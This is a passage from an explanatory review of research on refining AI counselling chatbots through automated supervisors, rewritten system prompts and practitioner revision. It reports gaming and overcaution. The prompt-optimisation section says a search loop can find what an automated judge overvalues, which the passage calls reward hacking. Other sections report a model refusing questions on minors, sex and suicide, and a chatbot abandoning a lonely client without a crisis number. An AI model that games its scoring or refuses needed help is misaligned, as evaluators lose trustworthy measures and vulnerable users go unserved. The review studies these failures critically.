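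They compared the MITI supervisor with no supervisor and with a generic one that checked for safety, helpfulness and empathy. With GPT-6 Sol as the counselling model, MI-adherent behaviours averaged 0.46 per turn with no supervisor, 0.47 with the generic supervisor and 1.10 with the MITI supervisor.

The generic supervisor sent back only 0.39% of replies, compared with 32.67% for the MITI supervisor, so its vague standard let nearly everything through. Because the model almost never received generic comments, the experiment doesn't test whether they would have helped on the third of replies that the MITI supervisor sent back. Witte and colleagues' control is better on this point because their therapist did receive generic comments.

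The same model triggered the revisions and scored the finished conversations, so higher scores on its scale are not surprising. Kim and colleagues therefore asked 60 mental health professionals to rate individual replies without knowing which had been revised. The revised replies scored higher on average for safety (4.43 against 4.03), empathy (4.37 against 4.09) and actionability (3.43 against 2.92). These ratings are stronger evidence than a simulated client's satisfaction, because the professionals had no part in the feedback and used a different scale.

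A clinician on the team also compared 48 replies before and after revision, and judged 30 of the revised versions better, 8 much the same and 10 worse. Some revisions had replaced an open question with a supportive statement, which gave the client less room to talk. GPT-6 Sol asked about half as many questions under MITI supervision (0.24 per turn instead of 0.47). Its score for encouraging change talk rose slightly, but it fell for three of the other four models tested. A supervisor that rewards warmth and collaboration can therefore make a counselling model worse at drawing out the client's own reasons for change.

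### Several supervisors, each with one job

*AutoCBT* (2025) uses several agents, which are models that each have their own role, instructions and memory. One is the counsellor and five others are supervisors, each responsible for one principle of CBT: empathy, identifying a distorted belief, challenging it, offering a strategy, and encouragement.

When the user sends a message, the counsellor decides whether to answer directly or ask for help. If it asks for help, it drafts a reply and sends the draft to one or more supervisors. It then reads their advice and repeats the decision until it chooses to answer the user. The researchers call this routing. The counsellor sometimes kept returning to the same supervisor, so the researchers let it consult each one only once. Supervisors also sometimes wrote a reply to the user instead of advising the counsellor, so the researchers made them begin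 with "Hello counsellor".

The researchers tested the system on 100 Chinese and 100 English questions from people seeking help, and it gave one final reply to each. GPT-4o-mini scored the replies on six criteria, for a total of 42 points.

| Model and language | Question only | CBT principles in the prompt | CBT principles and supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, Chinese | 32.3 | 36.5 | 37.5 |
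| Qwen 2.5, English | 33.7 | 37.4 | 38.4 |
| Llama 3.1, English | 34.8 | 36.7 | 37.3 |

Between 76% and 81% of the total gain came from putting the principles in the prompt, before any supervisor was involved. The counsellor's final replies scored higher than its first drafts by 1.2 points in Chinese and 0.8 in English. Even these small gains are hard to attribute to the supervisors' advice, because no condition had the counsellor write a second draft without it. Five of the six scoring criteria also correspond to the five supervisors, the same overlap as in Witte and colleagues' experiment.

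Five psychology professionals chose the best of the three replies to each question, and they chose AutoCBT's for more than 70% of the questions. This advantage is larger than the automated scores suggest, though part of it may also come from the extra draft.

Llama refused to answer nine of the English questions under at least one of the three methods. These questions concerned minors, sex and suicide, and the researchers left all nine out of Llama's scores. Its averages therefore exclude some of the questions where a good answer matters most. Within AutoCBT, Llama initially refused eight questions but only two after the supervisory stage, so feedback can apparently overcome a refusal. The scores don't cover the safety of the new answers.

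### Feedback that made a right answer wrong

Diagnosis is a firmer test than satisfaction or style because the researchers know the correct answer. In *MyMentorLLM*, Rizzi, Grecucci and Stella (2026) simulated 2,100 first CBT sessions in Italian. Each simulated patient had major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or borderline personality disorder. After the session, a model playing a trainee therapist made a diagnosis, an automated supervisor commented on the transcript, and the trainee could then revise the diagnosis.

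Feedback raised diagnostic accuracy in five of the seven conditions, which differed in the model and in whether the conversation was spoken or written. Accuracy for borderline personality disorder rose from 65.3% to 82.6%. For depression it fell from 91.0% to 82.6%, as some trainees changed a correct diagnosis to anxiety. Accuracy for anxiety barely changed. With the three disorders weighted equally, accuracy rose by about three percentage points.

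The two conditions that got worse both used the smallest model, Gemma 4 E2B. After feedback, it abandoned 12% to 16% of its correct diagnoses, while the larger models, apart from one at 4.8%, abandoned almost none. Rizzi and colleagues conclude that weak trainees defer too readily. But in nearly all conditions the same model played every part, so the smallest trainee also had the smallest supervisor and may instead have followed bad advice. Pairing it with a strong supervisor would help distinguish the two explanations.

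The supervisors also scored each session on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale. The smallest model gave its own written sessions an average of 56 out of 66, the highest of any condition. Human therapists averaged 31 in an earlier study. Judged by these scores alone, the smallest model would have looked like the best therapist, even though its diagnoses got worse with feedback.

### Noticing a rupture and repairing it

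A counsellor can also learn from the client's reaction, without any supervisor's opinion. Clinicians call a strain in the alliance a rupture. The client may withdraw, perhaps by giving shorter answers, or may openly object to what the counsellor is doing. Chai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Alliance Rupture and Repair in Simulating Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Dialogues*, built a system called ALLY that watches for ruptures and changes the counselling model's instructions when it finds one. It works as follows:

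1. Before the session, a model writes a plan of 12 to 14 goals for the counsellor. From the client's profile, the system also derives three or four kinds of remark that could hurt this client. The counsellor never sees them.
2. After each counsellor turn, another model judges whether the remark hurt. Fixed rules then move the client between four hidden states: intact, minor rupture, major rupture and repairing. The state affects how openly the client replies.
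3. An observer model reads the dialogue, without access to the hidden state, and judges whether there has been a rupture. After a minor one, the counsellor checks in with the client for one turn.
4. After a major one, the system pauses the plan and inserts four repair goals. The counsellor is to mention the change and ask about it, explore what felt difficult, acknowledge its own part, and agree with the client on how to continue.
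5. The system records what the client has asked for and revises the remaining goals if necessary.

In one session, the client is Laura, a daycare worker who has called herself the worst instructor since she forgot to bring a film for the children. The counsellor asks what planning activities well would look like. Laura answers, "I don't know. Never mind," and adds that she is probably just bad at the job. The observer reports a major rupture, and the counsellor asks how the exercise felt. Laura explains that she wanted help with how hard she is on herself, but the conversation had turned to doing her job better. The counsellor accepts that it steered her there. ALLY then rewrites four goals to address how she turns one mistake into a judgement of her whole ability.

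Across 228 sessions, the observer detected 57 of 59 major ruptures and 95 of 117 minor ones within two turns. It raised false alarms in 0.5% of the turns without a rupture. The counsellor resolved 55 of 57 major ruptures, as judged by the simulator's rules. These rates show that the system works as designed, but Chai and colleagues point out that their simulated clients show strain through a fixed set of signs, and so probably show it more clearly than real clients do.

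They also tested the parts of the system separately on 100 client profiles. An automated judge gave the full system 4.84 out of 6 on an adapted version of the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale. Without goal revision the score was 4.66, and without repair it was 4.22. The drop without repair partly results from the test's design, because the rules keep a client in a major rupture guarded until the counsellor responds to the strain. But the comparison does show that an ordinary counselling model often failed to respond to the strain unless told to.

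GPT-6 Luna both generated the sessions and judged them, so Chai and colleagues used a judge from another company to repeat the comparison between ALLY and five other collections of synthetic sessions. ALLY still ranked first. Twenty licensed therapists then read 20 of the episodes and rated the realism of the ruptures and the quality of the repairs and new plans. Their average ratings ranged from 3.52 to 3.72 out of 5, between the scale's labels for "moderately" plausible or appropriate and plausible or appropriate. The therapists did not see the same sessions without repair, so their ratings don't measure how much the repair goals helped.

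### When another round helps

Most of these systems correct a reply once or a few times. Kim and colleagues tried up to four rounds of revision and measured how many conversations met a quality threshold. The share rose from 69.0% before revision to 77.3%, 83.9%, 86.7% and 87.8% after one to four rounds. They recommend a single round because average MITI scores hardly improved after it. However, the second round still raised the share of conversations meeting the threshold by 6.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for the first.

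*Another Turn, Better Output?* (Javaji, Gauri and Zhu, 2025) tested repeated feedback outside counselling by having four models revise their work over 12 turns. The tasks covered scientific ideas, programming and mathematics, with 50 in each. Some runs used vague feedback such as "improve it", and others used specific feedback, such as asking for a more practical idea, faster code or a fuller explanation of each step.

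In mathematics, specific feedback greatly improved answers, but only if it was the right kind. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, initially got 6.9% of answers to difficult competition problems correct on average, and about 82% after 12 turns of being asked to elaborate. Asking it to "improve" the solution gave about 34%, and asking for an alternative method, also a specific request, gave no more than 22%. The 82% is surprisingly high for such a small model, possibly because the other language model that marked the answers against the correct solutions was too generous to long explanations.

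In programming, by contrast, the stronger models passed the most tests on the first turn, up to 90% for Claude Sonnet 4, and their pass rates often fell close to zero by the fourth. Under vague feedback, Claude's code grew to more than 40 times its original length. Specific feedback could also do harm. When the researchers repeatedly asked Claude for faster code, its score for keeping the solution in proportion to the problem fell from 9.34 to 2.44 out of 10.

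The design probably made this decline worse. At each turn, the model received only its own last output and the new instruction. Without the original task, it could drift from the requirements and had no way to check them. For counselling, the results are most relevant to long chats in which the application has dropped or summarised the beginning.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested whether feedback gives a model information it could not have worked out alone. They took good answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about code, mathematics and logic, and made four flawed versions of each. Each version contained a single error of a different type, such as a reversed condition in a program. A model then tried to improve the flawed answer with or without feedback. The model got a second attempt even without feedback,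 which is the control that AutoCBT lacked.

| Feedback | Errors fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors fixed by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

More informative feedback helped more, and the smaller model benefited most. But the stronger model found most of the errors when asked only to improve its answer. In a before-and-after comparison, all of those repairs would have looked like effects of the feedback.

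In real conversations, feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. An automated judge decided whether each reply had fixed the problem. It agreed poorly with a human check (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors), so these figures are less reliable.

Automated judges also had trouble recognising successful corrections. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected the planted errors that the larger model had fixed only with feedback, then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to compare the revisions made with and without it. Gemini chose the corrected answer only 54.6% of the time. The researchers found signs that it gave too much weight to style. In counselling, an automated judge could similarly choose a warm, fluent reply over one that acted on the client's objection.

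A client's objection may be more informative than these results suggest. Before testing the real conversations, Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed feedback that reflected one user's preferences, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan. Much of what a client tells a counsellor is also personal, so Laura's request that the counsellor check with her before changing the subject would probably have been removed.

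## Experiments that rewrite the system prompt

A correction can also go into the system prompt, where it applies to every client. Researchers test such a change by running a model on similar conversations under two prompts and comparing its responses.

### Three added instructions

Chiu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this kind in *A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists*. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2, which are now several generations old. They instructed each model to act as a professional therapist, using a short system prompt based on ones that people had shared on Reddit.

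Their framework, BOLT, sorts a counsellor's remarks into 13 behaviours: six kinds of reflection, three kinds of question, problem-solving, planning, normalising (reassuring clients that their feelings are understandable) and psychoeducation (explaining symptoms or treatment). For comparison, the team used transcripts of 259 MI sessions from public videos. Earlier researchers had judged 155 of these sessions to be high-quality and 104 low-quality. The models wrote single replies at points within these sessions and held whole conversations with clients simulated by GPT-4.

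GPT-4 offered problem-solving in 57.8% of its replies. The human average was 25.9%, with 21.2% in high-quality sessions and 30.5% in low-quality ones. Chiu and colleagues report the gap between GPT-4 and the human average as 31.9%, but this is a difference in percentage points, and GPT-4 offered solutions more than twice as often. It asked about emotions in 2.2% of replies, compared with the human average of 11.7%. But it did not share all the habits of poor counsellors, and it reflected clients' strengths in 39.1% of replies, three times the rate in high-quality sessions.

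The researchers then tried adding an instruction to the prompt. To reduce problem-solving, they told the model to "focus less on offering possible solutions to client's problem". They used two similar instructions to get more questions about the client's experiences and less normalising.

| Behaviour and intended change | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 70B | Llama 2 13B | High-quality human sessions |
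|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about experiences (more) | 29.9% to 57.0% | 31.4% to 43.9% | 48.0% to 46.5% | 40.1% to 32.3% | 48.9% |
| Problem-solving (less) | 47.6% to 26.5% | 40.1% to 39.2% | 34.3% to 20.2% | 28.0% to 12.4% | 21.2% |
| Normalising (less) | 21.9% to 10.5% | 21.9% to 20.5% | 9.6% to 4.5% | 13.7% to 4.7% | 17.8% |

Only GPT-4 made all three changes to a substantial degree. GPT-3.5 asked more questions when told to but barely reduced what it was told to reduce, while the Llama models made the reductions but barely asked more questions. A prompt that works on one model may therefore not work on another, so a service that changes its model needs to test its prompt again.

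The last column also shows that a change in the intended direction can go too far. GPT-4 ended up asking more questions and normalising less than good counsellors do. Both Llama models already normalised less than good counsellors, so the instruction moved them further from that standard. This comparison is only rough, because the models' starting rates in the prompt test differ from those in the main comparison, where GPT-4's problem-solving rate was 57.8%.

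A GPT-based classifier counted the behaviours, and it often made mistakes. Its average F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 57.7% on therapist behaviours, compared with 14.1% for random guessing. These errors alone are unlikely to explain the 21-point fall in problem-solving, but the new instruction may have changed how GPT-4 worded its advice. A classifier could easily count "Have you thought about joining a group?" as only a question, even though it is also a suggestion. Chiu and colleagues did not have people check the results.

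They suspect that the excess problem-solving comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, whose raters usually have no expertise in therapy and judge only the next reply. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. All four models had been through this kind of training, yet their excess over the human average ranged from 8.5 percentage points for the smaller Llama to 31.9 for GPT-4. Comparing one model before and after the training would test the explanation directly. The original prompt's instruction to "provide evidence-based therapy to help clients" may also have contributed, since a model could take it as a request for solutions.

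### A prompt built from 17 measurements

Chiu and colleagues chose three behaviours to change, while Huang and colleagues tried to derive a whole prompt from data. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell high-quality MI sessions from low-quality ones, found the 17 measured features that contributed most to its classifications, and wrote an instruction for each. They gave GPT-4 these instructions and asked it to reason step by step.

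Unsolicited advice was the most important feature, with nearly three times the weight of the next one, complex reflections. The corresponding instruction to GPT-4 was not to give advice without permission. Other features are harder to connect with counselling. Commas, apostrophes and the words "a" and "the" all counted against a session, so the prompt also included a warning against casual apostrophes.

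The new prompt reduced unsolicited advice, with a Cohen's *d* of −0.258. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and 0.2 is conventionally a small effect. The classifier predicted high quality for 46.84% of GPT-4's results with the new prompt, compared with 38.45% with the original and 52.69% for human therapists. Huang and colleagues call this measure user-perceived quality, although no users rated GPT-4's replies.

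The gain in predicted quality is weak evidence of better counselling because the classifier scored GPT-4 on the same features that the prompt was meant to change. Witte and colleagues' simulated client had a similar overlap with its automated supervisor. The classifier's training data may also have biased it against GPT-4. The original collection had only 133 dialogues, too many of them high-quality, so the team used GPT-4 to expand it to 598. If GPT-4 wrote most of the added low-quality examples, as balancing the collection would require, the classifier may have learned to associate GPT-4's writing style with poor counselling. That could explain why punctuation matters so much, and it would make GPT-4 compare less favourably with the therapists than it should.

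Several features moved in the wrong direction. The new prompt discouraged directive words such as "need" and "must" and words about health, but GPT-4 used more of both (*d* = 0.257 and 0.216). It also made fewer complex reflections (−0.143), which the prompt had asked for. Some of this may come from counting words without considering their meaning. For example, "You don't need to decide anything today" contains "need" but supports a client's autonomy.

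The two studies' findings on GPT-4's baseline behaviour also seem to conflict. In BOLT, it offered far more solutions than human counsellors, while Huang and colleagues found that it gave less unsolicited advice than therapists even under the original prompt (*d* = −0.234). The prompts, sessions and definitions all differed. For example, planning next steps with a client who has asked for help counts as problem-solving in BOLT but is not unsolicited advice.

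### Detailed prompts and newer models

Prompts have since become much longer. Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models*, tested ten models with a prompt that explains the counsellor's attitude in MI, the stages of a session and the main skills. It tells the model to identify the stage of the conversation before drafting a reply, and warns that ending every reply with a question can seem mechanical. The researchers arrived at this prompt by testing increasingly detailed versions.

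The models replied to clients in two sets of transcripts. For the 96 transcripts in the first set, an addiction psychiatrist also wrote the best replies she could, with no time pressure. The second set came from 34 recorded sessions with patients at an addiction clinic in South India. Two coders, who weren't told who had written the replies, scored them with the MITI.

Most of the models reached at least the "fair" standard on all four summary measures in the first set, and none produced behaviour that the MITI classes as non-adherent. The team then tried the three best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and the open-weight Gemma 3 27B, on the clinical sessions. About 96% of the models' reflections in these sessions were complex, compared with 39% of the psychiatrist's, and the models made at least 2.8 reflections per question, compared with the psychiatrist's 1.2. On a combined ranking that penalised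 long replies, Gemini came first in 26 of the 34 sessions and the psychiatrist in 7.

These results are much better than BOLT's, but the benchmark doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the prompt, because Jha and colleagues report no scores for the same models with a plain prompt. They point to an earlier study in which GPT-4o scored 2.5 and 2.7 out of 5 on the MITI's overall scores, and suggest that the study's simpler prompt may partly explain these low scores. However, GPT-4o also had to talk with human actors for 45 minutes in that study, which is a harder test.

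The benchmark is easier because the client's words never change. At each turn the model is given the human counsellor's earlier replies instead of its own, so a poor reply can't affect the rest of the session. In one clinical session, a man describes his father drinking alcohol straight in the morning. The psychiatrist asks, "No dilution?" and the man answers, "No, nothing." Gemini's reply at that point was a reflection about where the man draws the line on drinking. "No, nothing" makes little sense as a response to that, and nobody knows what he would have said instead.

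Blinding was also imperfect. The psychiatrist who wrote the human replies for the first set was one of the two coders, and could have recognised her own work. However, two psychiatrists who had no part in the coding were right only 56% of the time when they classified replies as human or AI. They knew that two-thirds of the replies came from a model, so they could have scored 67% by answering "AI" every time.

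In a Toronto study, *Alignment of Large Language Model Responses With Human Therapists in Motivational Interviewing*, Teferra, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4o mini's replies with what human therapists had said at the same moment. They gave the model a prompt explaining MI's principles and techniques and had it replace 3,706 therapist turns from 154 high-quality sessions. The sessions come from the collection that BOLT used.

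The researchers scored each pair of replies in two ways. Cosine similarity, which compares numerical representations of meaning (1 for a match, 0 for no similarity), averaged 0.29. An automated judge rated how well the model's reply fitted the context from 0 to 1, and its ratings averaged 0.72. The two scores were almost uncorrelated (−0.01), so a reply could differ greatly from the therapist's and still seem appropriate.

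Neither average means much alone. Two good therapists would also answer the same client differently, and without measuring how similar their replies are, it is impossible to tell whether 0.29 is low. The team also didn't test replies taken from the wrong conversation, which would show how easily the judge gives high marks. Their account of the worst matches is more informative. Therapists were often clarifying something or ending the session, while the model continued to reflect and keep the conversation going. Venkat Bhat, one of the researchers, told George and Gane (2026, *Testing AI Therapy Responses Before They Reach Patients*) that a reply can sound appropriate without being clinically equivalent to a therapist's.

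Both studies were published in 2026 but tested models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may follow a long prompt more reliably, although GPT-6 Sol still made large gains in MI-adherent behaviours when Kim and colleagues added a MITI supervisor.

### Skill, timing and benefit

Most of these results are rates of behaviour, which can improve even as the counselling gets worse. BOLT measures which behaviours a counsellor uses and when, but not how skilfully. Suppose the woman who has started drinking again hears, "Part of you wants to fail." That could be counted as a complex reflection, just like "You've been carrying this alone," even though the first is a hurtful guess and the second is close to what she said.

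Longer replies can also score higher without being more skilful. In the clinical sessions, the psychiatrist's typical remark was 7 words long, while the three models' medians ranged from 27 to about 46. Jha and colleagues warn that this difference may partly explain their models' lead. A well-timed "yeah" receives no code, even when it is the most natural response and keeps the client talking, whereas a complex reflection in its place raises the score. The scoring therefore makes a model that never gives such brief replies look more competent than a counsellor who knows when to use them.

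A fall in the overall rate of problem-solving doesn't show in which situations the model stopped offering solutions. Two models could each offer solutions in 26 of 100 replies, one to clients who had asked for practical help and the other to clients who had just begun to cry. In BOLT's main comparison, GPT-4 began planning 2.6 turns earlier than the average human counsellor and offered solutions 18.1 percentage points more often when clients shared negative emotions. Less problem-solving would be most welcome at these moments, but the prompt test reports only overall rates.

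None of these experiments measured whether clients improved. Jha and colleagues defend measuring fidelity as a first step, citing evidence that MI-adherent behaviours encourage change talk, which predicts clinical improvement. But that evidence comes from human counsellors, few of whom would have made 96% of their reflections complex, and the relationship may not hold so far outside the usual range. Most of the models Jha and colleagues tested also made little use of the behaviours they consider most closely tied to change talk, which are affirming, emphasising autonomy and seeking collaboration. A prompt can therefore raise the scores that are easiest to raise while these more valuable behaviours remain rare.

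### Strategies in place of scripts

The prompts described so far tell a model how to talk but let it decide the content of the session. For older therapy chatbots, experts wrote every line in advance, along with a tree of possible user answers that determined which line came next. These chatbots can say only what the experts approved, but they are rigid and take a lot of work to write.

Sun, de Wit and colleagues (2025), in *Script-Strategy Aligned Generation*, looked for a middle course. Fifteen people with degrees in clinical or health psychology wrote scripts, based on MI and CBT, to encourage physical activity. In an online experiment, 43 participants each tried four chatbots:

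- one that followed the scripts exactly
- a language model without the scripts
- a model fine-tuned on the scripts, meaning that further training changed its weights
- a model that received the scripts in its prompt

Both models that used the scripts did significantly better than the other two chatbots on measures including empathy, relevance and adherence to therapeutic principles. Of those two, the chatbot with fixed scripts lacked flexibility and the unaided model lacked structure. Putting the scripts in the prompt was enough to outperform both, so a service could get this benefit without training a model.

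Someone still had to write the scripts, though. In Script-Strategy Aligned Generation, experts write only the main topics, the key questions and, optionally, some advice. At each turn, the model predicts which strategy fits, such as asking, reflecting or advising, then writes a reply that uses it. On the topic of support from other people, an expert might write the question "Who could you be active with?" If the client answers that her friends have all moved away, the model can reflect before it goes on, even if no one foresaw that answer.

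Having the model choose a strategy in a separate step also makes its faults easier for a supervisor to correct. If the model chose to advise when it should have reflected, the supervisor can change the guidance on choosing a strategy. If it chose to reflect but did so clumsily, better examples may help more. The two faults are harder to tell apart when the prompt is a single instruction to "be a good MI counsellor".

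Sun and colleagues compared this method with a fully scripted prompt and a rule-based chatbot in a 10-day study with 21 people. The method matched the fully scripted prompt in therapeutic effectiveness while using less than 40% of the experts' dialogue content.

Experts clearly had less to write, but 21 people are too few to establish that the two methods work equally well. Even if every participant had used all three chatbots, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 0.64 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a smaller but worthwhile advantage for full scripts. The subject, exercise, was also fairly safe. A poorly chosen remark about suicide would do more harm, and a service may want experts to control the exact wording there.

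### Letting a model revise the prompt

In all of these studies, people wrote the prompts. A language model can also do the rewriting, which makes it possible to go through many feedback cycles without a person reading each conversation. The procedure, applied to counselling, would run as follows:

1. Run the current prompt in a batch of conversations with simulated clients.
2. Have a model criticise individual turns, for example "gave three tips before asking what had happened".
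3. Summarise the criticisms into a few recurring faults.
4. Have a model rewrite the prompt to address those faults.
5. Test the old and new prompts on held-out cases, which played no part in the criticism.
6. Keep the better prompt and repeat until the gains stop or the budget runs out.

If the procedure tries prompts *p<sub>0</sub>* to *p<sub>k</sub>*, it keeps the one with the highest average score

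*S*(*p*) = (1/*n*) Σ *s*(*c<sub>i</sub>*, *p*)

where *c<sub>1</sub>* to *c<sub>n</sub>* are the held-out cases and *s* is the score that a judge gives the conversation on each case. The search improves whatever *s* measures, and nothing else has any influence on which prompt survives.

Hsien-Chin Lin and colleagues developed a version called Reinforced Prompt Optimisation in *Prompt Reinforcing for Long-term Planning of Large Language Models* (2025). It borrows two ideas from reinforcement learning. Feedback covers each turn as well as the final result, so the rewriting model can identify where a conversation began to go wrong. The rewriting model also receives earlier prompts with their feedback, which makes it less likely to undo earlier improvements when fixing a new fault.

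GEPA, from Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), keeps several prompts instead of only the current best. A model reads records of a few attempts, writes an explanation of what went wrong and proposes a new prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same cases, GEPA tests it on a larger set. It then picks prompts to develop further from those that score best on at least one case, even if their average is lower. In counselling, one prompt might be best with ambivalent drinkers and another with people in crisis, and GEPA can build on both instead of discarding the one with the lower average.

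The evidence for both methods comes from tasks other than counselling. Lin and colleagues reported improvements in turning users' questions into database queries over several turns and in dialogues with a practical goal, such as booking. Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on tasks that included checking claims and answering questions using several documents. GEPA scored up to 20% higher than a standard reinforcement-learning method, with up to 35 times fewer attempts.

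A database query either returns the right data or doesn't, so a better score usually means a better system. In counselling, the score would probably come from an automated judge, and such judges have trouble ranking single replies and tend to score empathy too generously. A loop that tries dozens of prompts gives the model many chances to find what the judge overvalues. The prompt would then raise the score without improving the counselling, which is reward hacking without any training. If *s* rewarded complex reflections, the procedure could easily produce a model that makes one in every reply and never gives a simple acknowledgement such as "yeah".

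Choosing the best of many prompts also exaggerates the gain. Suppose ten prompts are equally good, and their average scores vary independently by chance, with a standard error of 2 points. The highest score will, on average, be about 3 points above the prompts' true level. Held-out cases used to choose a prompt are no longer a fair test of it, so the chosen prompt needs a final test on cases the search never used.

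The method has one safeguard that training lacks, because it produces a prompt that a clinician can read before it is used with clients, as counsellors do when they refine prompts by hand over months. The clinician could easily spot and delete a rule such as "never offer information until the client has explored their feelings". But a reader can't always predict how a model will apply a rule, as Huang and colleagues found when GPT-4 used more of the words it had been told to avoid. The final test therefore needs some clients for whom listening first is the wrong response. One could be the man whose hands have been shaking since he stopped drinking, and the score should depend on whether the model tells him where to get medical help.

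## Studies in which practitioners refine a chatbot over time

Practitioners can also revise a prompt themselves over weeks or months by talking to the chatbot, discussing what went wrong and changing the instructions. They may notice faults that a fidelity scale or an automated judge would miss. But few of these projects test the first prompt against the last, so it is often hard to tell what the revisions achieved.

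### Eighteen months of work on CBT prompts

Iftikhar and colleagues followed one such project from May 2023 to October 2024. Seven peer counsellors from an online support platform, all trained in CBT techniques, wanted to find out whether a language model could lead a whole CBT session. They wrote system prompts for seven models, ranging from GPT-3 to Claude 3 Sonnet, and held 110 sessions in which they played the client. They met weekly to discuss the model's behaviour and revised the prompts as they went. A researcher observed these meetings but gave no advice on the prompts.

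Three licensed psychologists, who had no part in writing the prompts, then reviewed 27 simulated sessions. The researchers created the sessions from public transcripts of clients talking to human peer counsellors. At each turn, they gave the model the conversation so far and had it write the next reply. They sorted the comments from both groups of practitioners into 41 categories, merged these into 15 ethical violations and grouped those under five themes.

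| Theme | Violations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of contextual adaptation | Rigid use of a method; dismissing the client's lived experience | The model repeatedly labelled quite different thoughts as black-and-white thinking |
| Poor therapeutic collaboration | One-sided conversation; imposing solutions; validating unhealthy beliefs; "gaslighting" | The model's replies were so long that a psychologist compared the session to a lecture |
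| Deceptive empathy | Empathic phrases that imply a self; posing as a companion | "Oh, dear friend. I see you," to a client whose mother had died |
| Unfair discrimination | Gender, cultural and religious bias | Messages about a female perpetrator triggered warnings, but messages about a male one did not |
| Lack of safety and crisis management | Mishandling a crisis; missing the limits of its competence; abandoning the client; greater risk for users who know less about therapy | The model told a lonely client that it couldn't help, and gave no crisis number |

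A fidelity scale could easily miss rigid use of a method. CBT therapists teach clients to recognise black-and-white thinking, which means seeing things as all good or all bad. A model that applies this label to everything is still using a CBT technique, and Iftikhar and colleagues describe this behaviour as high in fidelity but low in flexibility.

The model could also miss what a client cared about. One client from the Global South had broken family rules and felt sad about hurting their mother. The model replied that a person's worth does not depend on what someone else says or does. The client hadn't asked about self-worth, and the reply left out the family.

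Some of the violations depend on the reviewer's therapeutic approach. In one session, a client said she felt her father wished she had never been born. The model called this a very significant pain and repeated her feeling that she was a burden. All three psychologists thought the reply had reinforced a harmful belief that a CBT therapist would have helped her examine. A coder using the MITI would probably have counted the same reply as a reflection.

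Other reported problems are hard to assess from outside. The evidence for "gaslighting" includes a counsellor's report that the model blamed the counsellor's own actions for contributing to their mental health problems. CBT looks at how behaviour can keep a problem going, so the remark could have been cruel or fairly ordinary. Readers can't check the wording because the counsellors' sessions are private. The uneven warnings about male and female perpetrators may have come from the platform's moderation system rather than the model.

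### What a better prompt could fix

A prompt could probably correct several of these faults. It can limit the length of replies and, as Chiu and colleagues showed with GPT-4, discourage the model from offering solutions. It can also tell the model to look for other explanations before naming a thinking error. A psychologist wanted the model to give the lonely client a crisis number and explain the limits of its training, both with compassion, and a developer could write that into the prompt too.

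Another psychologist said that the best outcome would have been to hand the client directly to someone with more training. That requires staff who are ready to take over, which a prompt cannot provide. A prompt also cannot hold anyone accountable, as a licensing board does with human psychologists.

The objection to simulated empathy also concerns the role more than the wording. The psychologists regarded any phrase in which the model refers to itself, such as "I understand", as deceptive because there is no self behind it. A prompt could ban those phrases and allow "That sounds exhausting." But one counsellor complained that the model's replies to suicidal thoughts felt cold, and a ban could easily make that worse. It is also unclear whether clients are deceived. Someone who knows they are talking to a program may take "I understand" as a courtesy, and the researchers didn't ask any clients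 what they believed.

Iftikhar and colleagues doubt that prompting will be enough. To the objection that the prompts were simply bad, they answer that writing a good one takes clinical and technical knowledge that many users lack. This is a fair point about people who turn a general assistant into a therapist by themselves, but it applies less to a service whose own clinicians write and test the prompt.

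The study can't show whether 18 months of revision made the chatbots better. The researchers did not keep an unrevised prompt for comparison or count violations for each version, so a fault that persisted to the end may still have become much rarer. The coding was qualitative, and they report no measure of how consistently different people would apply the 15 categories. They also don't report how often the human counsellors in the original transcripts committed the same violations.

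Because the transcripts were replayed, the psychologists could not see how a client would have reacted to the model. Jha and colleagues' clinical sessions had the same limit. All the models date from 2024 or earlier. Their faults are still worth checking for in a newer model, but these results can't show how often they would occur there.

### What reviewers found in real conversations

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating an LLM-Powered Chatbot for Cognitive Restructuring*, collected conversations with real users rather than replaying transcripts. Their GPT-4 chatbot, CRBot, guided users through cognitive restructuring, the part of CBT in which a client identifies a distressing thought, weighs the evidence for it and looks for a more balanced one. Five mental health professionals helped write the prompt and its ten example dialogues. Nineteen people aged 18 to 23, none with severe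 symptoms, then held 95 conversations with CRBot. Four other professionals commented aloud as they read the logs.

The reviewers agreed that CRBot followed the steps of cognitive restructuring, and they liked many of its questions. Most of their complaints were about how it handled particular answers:

- It said "That's a great example" to a user who had barely given one.
- It treated "maybe" as agreement, although one reviewer said that clients who say "maybe" often mean something closer to no.
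- When a user sent several short, uninterested replies in a row, it carried on to the next step.
- It challenged a user's anger at someone, which a reviewer thought might be healthy.
- It suggested that a user who had forgotten a friend's birthday should explain that they forgot. The user answered that this would be rude.

CRBot's messages averaged about 29 words, but it still wrote 23,542 words in total, while the users wrote 8,924, a ratio of 2.6 to 1. Limiting message length may stop a chatbot from lecturing, but it doesn't ensure that the client does most of the talking.

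Many of these faults resemble those on Iftikhar and colleagues' list, including unwanted advice, too much validation and disregard for context. Yet Wang and colleagues report that their reviewers identified no ethical concerns, despite being asked to look for them. CRBot's users had milder problems, which may explain part of the difference. Iftikhar and colleagues also set out to match faults to professional codes, and a psychologist working from such a code may call something a violation that another professional would call clumsy.

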